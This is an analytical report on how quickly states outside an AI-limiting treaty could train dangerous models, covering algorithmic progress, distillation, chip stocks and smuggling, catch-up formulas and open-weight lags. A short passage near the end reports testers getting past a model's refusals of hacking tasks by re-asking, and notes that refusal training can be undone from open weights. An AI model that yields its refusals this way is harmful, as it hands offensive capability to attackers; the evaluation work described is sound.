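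Barnett also found that a cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2. The draft treaty allows twice that much hardware outside declared facilities, so on this measure about half of past innovations could have been made at sites its inspectors would never visit. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably have enough hardware for current research.

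This conclusion is stronger than the data can support. The catalogue counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the savings. It leaves out failed experiments, which may use most of the compute spent on research, and often leaves out the later work that confirmed an innovation at scale. It also excludes post-training and everything that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not published. But the researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and look for methods suited to small systems.

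The compute needed for research is also rising. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the combined speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continue until 2028, the typical innovation will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with a few dozen chips could have produced many of the innovations of the 2010s but would struggle to produce a typical one in 2028.

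Small experiments can also mislead. Some innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI. Conversely, a compute-dependent method can look useless in a small test. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that skilled researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many of these effects, and few outsiders could run experiments of that size.

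An outsider avoids most of the work of discovery by copying. Barnett traced the origins of 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and only 5 came from DeepSeek. Even that share is probably an overestimate, because developers tend to cite their own work. As long as leading laboratories or universities publish their methods, the work of discovery does little to hold back a state that can follow the literature. It becomes a constraint once the coalition stops publishing.

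### Better data

Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be better data. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute about a million times as efficiently. But the two models' designs are too similar to explain such a difference. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better training data accounts for most of the gains that increased compute doesn't explain.

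*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the study took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. It trained models on different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

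These gains suit a state outside the agreement because they appear in very small runs and anyone can download the text. The draft treaty's 16 H100s could perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about ten minutes. Such a state needs no secret algorithm or large cluster to benefit from others' work collecting and filtering web pages.

Larger training runs may benefit less from better text. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one can absorb poor text without much harm. The paper on the experiment suggests this, and Forethought cites research claiming that filtering becomes counterproductive with enough compute. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, which developers can refine only so far.

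Leading companies increasingly rely on data that isn't publicly available. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reasoning training, and that Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion. A state could pay its own experts to write such material, but having a stronger model write it would be much cheaper.

### Distillation

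Training on ordinary text is inefficient because the text shows a model only one continuation of each sentence, and much of it has nothing to do with the skills the developer wants. In distillation, a stronger model, the *teacher*, can write thousands of worked solutions to the problems that a weaker model, the *student*, should learn to solve. A developer that can run the teacher on its own chips can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carries more information than the single word in a text.

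The student needs less compute because the teacher has already learned these skills from raw data, which takes a lot of compute. DistilBERT, which had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher BERT, cut training compute about 33-fold. That is more than three years of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year, or about a year and a half at 10-fold. But BERT was an early and fairly small model whose parameters were public. An outsider that can only send questions to a company's model and read the answers gets less information from it.

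Other developers also learn from frontier models, though it is hard to tell how much this contributes to their progress. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, with less training compute. Ho finds this less mysterious if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, but he doesn't estimate how much distillation contributed. He also cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that distillation only partly explains why Chinese models keep pace with American ones.

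Distillation may not fully explain rapid catch-up, since researchers tried to exclude distilled models in some of the studies that found very fast progress. It is uncertain whether they succeeded, because developers do not always disclose where their training data came from. The web also now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model can learn from stronger ones without its developer intending it.

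### If stronger models stop appearing

If a coalition stopped training stronger models, outsiders could still train their own models on the outputs of its existing ones, a method called distillation. If it also closed access to those models, outsiders would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, any answers they had collected, and every published method. Laws and better security might protect what the coalition had not yet released, but they could not recall the rest. Outsiders could therefore use distillation to catch up with the best open-weight model.

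Beyond that level, outsiders could train on text from their own best model, but *Pretraining progress is mostly data* leaves open whether such text can extend a limited stock of human writing without making models worse. Among the other sources of improvement, small changes to the transformer add little, public text offers diminishing returns, and compute-dependent innovations mainly help those with more compute.

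The same experiment did not include synthetic data, so it gives a rough idea of how fast progress would be without a teacher. Moving from the recipe and text of 2019 to those of 2025 cut the compute needed about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold reduction takes about ten years, compared with two years at 10-fold a year.

The true rate for an isolated outsider is probably higher than 1.57-fold a year. The experiment left out post-training and, according to the paper, was too small to capture improvements that matter mainly at scale. But it used recipes and text from a period when leading laboratories published a great deal, and an isolated outsider would no longer have that help. A rate of 1.5- to 3-fold a year seems reasonable for pre-training. Reasoning training could push it higher, particularly if outsiders already have an open-weight reasoning model to build on.

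## How far do older chips widen the circle of capable states?

Even if an isolated outsider's algorithms improve only 2-fold a year, the number of chips it needs to train a model of a given capability halves each year. Meanwhile, it can buy more chips, including older ones. A chip from 2020 or 2022 can do the same arithmetic as the latest one, but more slowly and with more electricity.

### Why the number of chips matters more than the share

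A state's share of the world's AI chips is a fair guide to whether it can lead, because the leaders compete to run the largest training runs. But training a model of a fixed capability takes a certain number of operations, however many chips everyone else owns, so a state's share is a poor guide to whether it can train one.

Suppose a state owns 2,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, and a dangerous model takes 20,000 to train in a reasonable time. The state has 0.01% of the world's chips and a tenth of what it needs. Over the next year the world's stock triples and the state buys nothing, so its share falls to about 0.003%. If the compute needed to train the model falls 10-fold over that year, the state will have enough chips to train it. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year instead, the state will have to wait just over two years.

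Barnett applies the same reasoning to inspection. Even if governments can easily track a large share of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for a large training run.

### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled during that year. Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. The capacity added each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. At the 2.6-fold annual growth in total capacity most recently reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the stock would reach around 50 million by the end of 2026.

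Customs records and production data suggest that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together received about 18%, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents out of a stock of 20 million.

A US-led coalition would have influence over some of those 3.6 million, because American companies also build data centres abroad. Ownership is more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

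These figures are least reliable for the oldest chips. The ownership data have weaker coverage before 2023, and the sales data cover only the main AI chips of five designers, which leaves out consumer graphics cards. H100-equivalents also measure only peak arithmetic speed, leaving out a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which affect how well it works in a large training run.

### What happens to chips when better ones arrive

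According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Progress was faster between 2016 and 2022. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 flagship, the P100, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Part of that gain came from using fewer bits for each number, and developers have already made most of the easy gains from this.

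Better hardware quickly pushes older chips out of the largest training runs. For chips from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on the chip was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. If that pattern holds, the H100, released in 2022, would leave frontier training in about 2026, and the chips that companies bought in the 2023 surge would become available for other work.

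A state outside the agreement loses little by using older chips. An A100, Nvidia's flagship of 2020, is equivalent to about 0.315 of an H100. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, one year of algorithmic progress roughly makes up for having A100s instead of H100s.

So far, older chips have not become cheap. The price of renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in the second half of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Demand for AI services then jumped, and providers sold out of H100s for immediate use between February and April 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. SemiAnalysis' composite index barely moved, perhaps because it gives more weight to the largest cloud companies.

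Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows a similar pattern across 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the price of chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changed over that period, so the comparison is rough.

An owner who can rent out an H100 at these prices has little reason to sell it cheaply. A slump in demand for AI, or a large enough supply of new chips, could change that. There is little public evidence on how many used chips cross borders when large operators replace them.

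Governments also let companies sell new chips with older designs. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips. At the end of 2025, China had computing power equal to about two million H100s.

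### How many older chips a training run takes

The draft treaty's ban begins at runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of chips needed to finish a run of that size, or one ten times larger, in 90 days depends on the chip's speed and how much of that speed the developer can use.

An H100 has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and about half that with the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach 40% of the 16-bit speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 then performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and one A100 about 9.7 × 10²⁰. Dividing the size of the run by these amounts gives the number of chips needed. The cost estimate uses average prices from the cloud marketplace Akash, which listed an H100 at $2.73 an hour and an A100 at $1.49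 in early November 2026.

| Chip | Number for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | Rental cost | Number for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 325 | $1.9 million | 3,250 | $19 million |
| A100 (2020) | 1,030 | $3.3 million | 10,300 | $33 million |

The older A100 costs less per hour than the newer chip but about 70% more for the same work. Even so, the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP on A100s is small for a government.

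The 40% assumption may be slightly high. Judging by its chip-hours, DeepSeek-V3 reached about 30% on H800 chips, which have the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100. At that rate, every number in the table would rise by a third. But a developer that can train partly with 8-bit numbers would need fewer H100s. At 40%, the draft treaty's 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with the two years Scher and colleagues calculated for full speed.

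Rental prices are useful for comparing costs, but an outsider may not be able to rent. Most large cloud companies are American, and a coalition could tell them to refuse outsiders. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, buying 325 of them would cost about $11 million and buying 3,250 about $110 million, not counting networking, buildings, electricity, engineers or failed experiments.

### Smuggled chips

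Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sells. The medians are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively.

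The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Most of the smuggling allegations have not been proven in court. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Both estimates agree with Epoch AI's, but this is limited support because all three rely partly on the same method.

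China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

All this evidence concerns China, which has a large market and many middlemen. A smaller state outside the agreement would find it harder to build a smuggling network, but it would also need far fewer chips. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, which Epoch AI counts as 2,400 H100s. On the assumptions used above, those chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The order implies a price of $50,000 per chip, and two other reported cases imply about the same. That is roughly half above the H100's launch price, which probably would not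 deter a government.

### Chips from outside the established supply chain

Huawei is the main AI chip producer with some independence from the supply chain behind Nvidia's. Until the United States tightened its controls, though, it relied on processors from Taiwan's TSMC and on imported high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate that Huawei's output rose from 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was only 200,000 chips, but it may count only those made entirely in China.

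Memory now limits production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1% through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese memory. It also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

Huawei's share of the world market is very small, but 325 H100-equivalents are less than a thousandth of its estimated 2025 output. If China joins the coalition, inspectors can count Huawei's chips as they leave the factory. Otherwise, Huawei could supply other states outside the coalition, although Chinese developers would compete for the same chips.

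### Consumer graphics cards

Graphics cards made for video games can also train AI models, and cloud providers already rent some of them out. The number of these cards matters little while a dangerous model needs thousands of fast chips working closely together. Barnett is concerned about the point at which one consumer card is enough. Limits on compute would probably be unworkable by then.

That point seems some way off. One H100 running for 90 days falls short of 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of about 3,250. If the compute needed fell 10-fold a year, the gap would close in about three and a half years. If it fell 3-fold a year, that would take more than seven years. A consumer card would take longer because it is slower and has less memory. Nobody knows whether either rate can continue that long.

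### Training across several sites

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, which must then exchange data over long distances. According to Barnett, this could undermine an agreement if the techniques advance far enough to train a dangerous model.

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents that month to 300,000 in June 2025. Multi-site training runs would have to grow more than 3-fold a year to gain on it. But a state outside the agreement does not need to match the largest data centre. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, multi-site training could become sufficient for one while still falling further behind the leaders.

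### What governments can still track or reverse

New chips are the easiest to track because few factories and suppliers are involved. Barnett thinks this concentration will probably last, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Most existing capacity is also in relatively few large data centres, which governments could monitor if they agreed to.

Chips that companies have already sold in small lots are harder to find, and smuggled chips may leave no trace in sales or financial records. Barnett rates losing the ability to track existing chips as difficult to reverse, and says widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. There is more hope for chips that a government has hidden in its own facilities, because a later government could declare them, but that would take strong political support. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before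 it starts.

Barnett also considers advances in multi-site training difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Consumer cards are probably already impossible to track, since shops sell them to the public without recording where they end up.

At the current growth rate, manufacturers have yet to make about 60% of the chips that will exist a year from now. A coalition that began tracking production today could therefore soon be tracking most of the world's AI compute. The chips already sold would still matter, because even Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about 90 times the number needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

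## How long before an outsider reaches a given capability?

An outsider can train a model of a given capability once it has enough compute. A government can calculate roughly when that will happen if it can estimate the outsider's current compute, the compute currently required, and how fast each is changing.

### The formula

Let *C* be the training compute that the capability needs now, and *B* the most compute the outsider can put into one training run now. The need falls by a factor *g* each year, so after *t* years it is *C*/*g*^*t*. The outsider's compute grows by a factor *b* each year, so after *t* years it is *B* × *b*^*t*. The two amounts are equal when

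*C*/*B* = (*g* × *b*)^*t*

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / (ln *g* + ln *b*)

Suppose Capability X would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and a state owns 325 H100s, which can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The state would need 100 times more compute than it has (*C*/*B* = 100). If it buys no more chips (*b* = 1) and the compute required falls 10-fold a year, *C*/*B* falls to 10 after one year and to 1 after two, when the state has enough compute.

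The table gives the time for other rates. A yearly factor of 3 is the traditional estimate, 10 is a central estimate from recent evidence, and 60 is the highest average that Scher measured. The factor of 1.5 is the low end for an outsider cut off from the leaders' work.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Years to close a hundredfold gap, no new chips (*b* = 1) | Years if chips double annually (*b* = 2) | Extra years if *C* is ten times larger, no new chips |
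|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | just under 1 | 0.6 |

*C* is the hardest number to estimate before someone has trained a model with the capability. Even then, the first model's compute is only an upper limit. A tenfold error in *C* changes the answer by ln 10 / (ln *g* + ln *b*) years. This is about two years if the fall is 3-fold a year and seven months if it is 60-fold, so the error matters less when progress is fast. A tenfold error in *B* changes the answer by the same amount.

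For an outsider that can copy the leaders, the most important unknown is *g*. Ho's 80% interval for *g* is 2 to 50, so closing a hundredfold gap could take between 1.2 and 6.6 years. If *g* is 10, it takes 2.0 years. A tenfold error in *C* either way would change that to one or three years, and tripling the chips every year instead of buying none would shorten it only to 1.4 years.

Chips matter much more for an isolated outsider. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 1.5-fold a year, a state that triples its chips every year closes the gap in about three years, while a state that buys none takes more than eleven.

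The formula gives the date when the training run can start, so the length of the run must be added to get the finish date. A longer run does more arithmetic, so it can start earlier, but it has to use the algorithms available at the start. The outsider finishes soonest with a run of 1/(ln *g* + ln *b*) years. With no new chips, that is about eleven months at a 3-fold fall and five months at a 10-fold fall. In the hundredfold example at a 3-fold fall, an eleven-month run would finish after about 3.9 years and a 90-day run after about 4.4.

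### How far followers trail today

The formula needs checking against what developers with less compute have achieved. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

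Epoch AI's test for catching up is lenient. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to score higher outright lengthens the lag to six months.

Epoch AI warns that even four months may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. That correction may be too large, because people who test open Chinese models privately often run them through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the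 models' performance.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model matched American models about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which included two tests that developers could not have trained on, it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. The gap with the newest American model was largest on practical work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% to the American model's 100% on a mathematics competition, but 44% to its 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

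The lag is similar when measured by country. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag directly for one dangerous skill, hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. In October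 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3.

Some measures suggest a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence calculation that the top Chinese models score only 3% below their American rivals (81.1 points against 83.4) on LiveBench, a public set of questions and puzzles. A difference in score does not convert into a length of time, though, and most evidence that does measure time points to a gap of four to eight months.

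These lags imply a high value of *g*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure it calls speculative, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. If the two models are equally capable, as CAISI's tests suggest, the compute needed to reach that capability fell nearly sevenfold in eight and a half months, or about 15-fold a year. That agrees with the estimates of 10-fold to 20-fold a year for catch-up progress, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

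### Why these lags may mislead about a halt

All of these followers had something to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines how companies with around a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close. Ho doubts that the followers invent better methods faster, because experiments need compute and the leaders can pay more for researchers. The followers learn from the leaders' methods and distil their models.

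Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. Distillation also takes little data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

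Distillation becomes less effective as the student model shrinks, which matters for a state with few chips. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

An essay in the newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most slightly to Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The essay credits Moonshot's skill in scaling up known methods, although learning those methods is also a form of copying.

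Recent restrictions may show whether the lag can be lengthened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. American officials had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Because both changes came at about the same time, it would not be clear how much each contributed to a longer lag.

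The followers in these comparisons are also far richer than most outsiders. A seven-month lag with a tenfold gap in compute implies *g* × *b* is about 52 a year. For a follower whose compute grows 3-fold a year, *g* would be about 17. At the same value of *g* × *b*, a state with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would trail by 14 months, and one with a thousandth by 21 months. Smaller states would probably take longer, since their compute may grow more slowly and some innovations help only in large runs.

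This is close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect the next closest actor to need after a halt by the United States and China alone. If the actor buys no chips, the formula gives a hundredfold compute gap for a two-year lag when the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, but only a ninefold gap when it falls 3-fold a year. Their guess fits an outsider with perhaps a hundredth of the frontier's compute, provided the compute needed keeps falling at about the faster rate.

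But an outsider that catches up with the point where the leaders stopped has not yet reached anything more dangerous. Suppose the coalition halts at a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Capability X would take 10²⁷ with the methods of that time. If the compute needed falls 10-fold each year, an outsider with 10²⁴ FLOP can match the coalition's last model in two years. But it starts with a thousandth of the compute needed for X, and it has no existing model with X to copy.

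If the compute needed for X falls only 1.5- to 3-fold a year, a reasonable range for an isolated outsider, the thousandfold gap takes 6 to 17 years to close without new chips. If the outsider doubles its chips every year, the gap takes 4 to 6 years to close. A constant rate is not a reliable assumption over 17 years, but the calculation shows how much longer X could take than the observed lags suggest.

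The distinction also matters to governments that treat their lead as time in which they can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. A measured lag of seven months is reasonable evidence of how soon those projects would catch up, but weak evidence of how fast they would advance afterwards, with no American models to learn from.

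### Sudden increases in an outsider's chips

The formula assumes that an outsider's compute grows smoothly, but a government can buy many chips at once. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state outside the agreement that was far behind and suddenly acquires enough chips to train at the agreement's limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can stay ahead of such a state.

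In the hundredfold example, the state could close the gap by owning 32,500 H100s instead of 325. They would cost about $1.1 billion at the H100's launch price and draw roughly 40 megawatts. If the state could build the data centre in four months and train the model in three, it would have the model in about seven months rather than two to four years.

A long estimate from the formula therefore depends on the assumption that nobody will sell the outsider the chips. If the state can buy them, the estimate shows how long it could wait to save money, but it could reach the capability sooner by spending more.

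### Skill, data and failed experiments

*C* covers only the final training run. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and Ho reports that MiniMax and its Chinese competitor Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy so much. If an outsider needs three times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, and has to do both in the same period, the gap becomes four times larger. That adds about 15 months to the lag if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, and about seven months if it falls 10-fold.

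The formula also assumes that a state has the engineers and data it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Ho thinks this is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A small state would find it even harder to recruit such researchers. But skilled people can manage with little help from the original developer. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release.

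No one has a reliable way to convert a shortage of engineers into years of delay. The formula's answer is therefore better read as the earliest date for an outsider that trains its own model with the chips it is expected to have. Whether the state has the people to meet that date should be judged separately.

### Jumps in capability

Real progress is also less steady than a constant *g* implies. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months by comparing open models with closed models released before those jumps, and it cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

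*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, so open models were improving while the capability gap grew.

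A sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency can also help an outsider. If one new method cut the compute needed for Capability X tenfold, and the outsider learned of it, its wait would shrink by about two years at a 3-fold yearly fall in required compute, or by one year at a 10-fold fall.

### The compute needed to run the model

A trained model is useful only to someone with enough chips to run it, but for some kinds of harm this is hardly an obstacle. AISI calculated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, limited to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and the true cost may differ. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

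The chips needed to run a single copy are also easy to get. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. That estimate is based on benchmarks, and smaller models often do worse on tasks that need broad knowledge.

The compute needed to run a model matters more if the danger comes from scale, such as a state using thousands of copies to do research. The same formula applies, with *C* replaced by the compute needed to run all the copies and *B* by the chips the state has for running them.

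Suppose a state wants to run 100,000 copies of a model at once, each copy keeps one H100 busy, and the state has 1,000 H100s. If it buys no more and running costs keep falling 3.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found, its chips will be enough after about four years. The state might be able to train the model after two years and then have to wait two more to use it as planned. A coalition should therefore estimate both when the state could train the model and when it could run enough copies, and use the later date when the harm requires many copies.

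### Published and stolen weights

All of these calculations assume that the outsider trains the model itself. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), the time to reach its capabilities falls to zero for anyone who can run it. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

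A coalition therefore has less time than an estimate based on training alone would suggest. If outsiders can already download open-weight models that are four to eight months behind the frontier, then after a halt today, even those with few chips would have a model as capable as the best of four to eight months ago. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a couple of years would apply only to training a model that matches the newer ones. Outsiders could also continue training a downloaded model, which should take much less compute than training one from scratch.

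How capable those models are depends on company decisions that compute trends can't predict. Ho notes that Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and that Meta, which once championed open models, has since wavered. DeepSeek's success with R1, however, led Baidu, another Chinese company, to begin publishing its models. Chinese companies currently make most of the leading open-weight models, so whether China belongs to the coalition affects how soon other countries get the next one.

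Theft has the same effect for the state that carries it out. Weights take up little storage, so they are easy to copy once someone has access to them. The coalition can see a publication and respond to it, but after an undetected theft it would go on planning as if the state did not yet have the capability.

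## Is the danger a fixed capability or the gap behind the leaders?

A coalition can estimate when an outsider will be able to train a model with Capability X, but whether that counts as the coalition failing may depend on what the other states can do by then.

An *absolute threshold* is a fixed capability level that counts as dangerous no matter who else has reached it, so the coalition expires when the first outsider gets there. A *relative threshold* measures danger by how far an actor is behind or ahead of others. Under a relative threshold, governments might tolerate an outsider that reaches Capability X two years after the leaders, because the leaders have had two years to prepare and now have better defensive systems.

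The choice affects which controls are worth having. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes *frontier targets* from *fixed-capability targets*. Governments can follow progress towards human-level AI by watching the largest training runs, which keep getting more expensive. To stop terrorists from getting help with smallpox, they have to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner thinks that controls on chip exports are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement, but can realistically reduce the number of actors able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips.

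### How a lead can protect the leaders

Because of the performance effect, the leaders can have a stronger model by the time an outsider trains one with Capability X. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the stronger model for defence. For example, leading companies could offer tools that detect attacks by weaker models or automatically recognise disinformation.

Leaders also have more chips for running models. If both sides had equally good models, a defender with 100 times as many chips could still run 100 times as many copies.

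Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to be largest over individuals, whereas authoritarian states and irresponsible companies could train models much closer to the frontier. The argument is therefore weaker for a coalition worried about outside states than for police worried about lone hackers.

Toner also argues that governments can use the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare for what they know bad actors will soon be able to do. They could help the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, and build the abilities of the best models into defensive software before attackers have them. They could prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Toner offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity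 or biosecurity.

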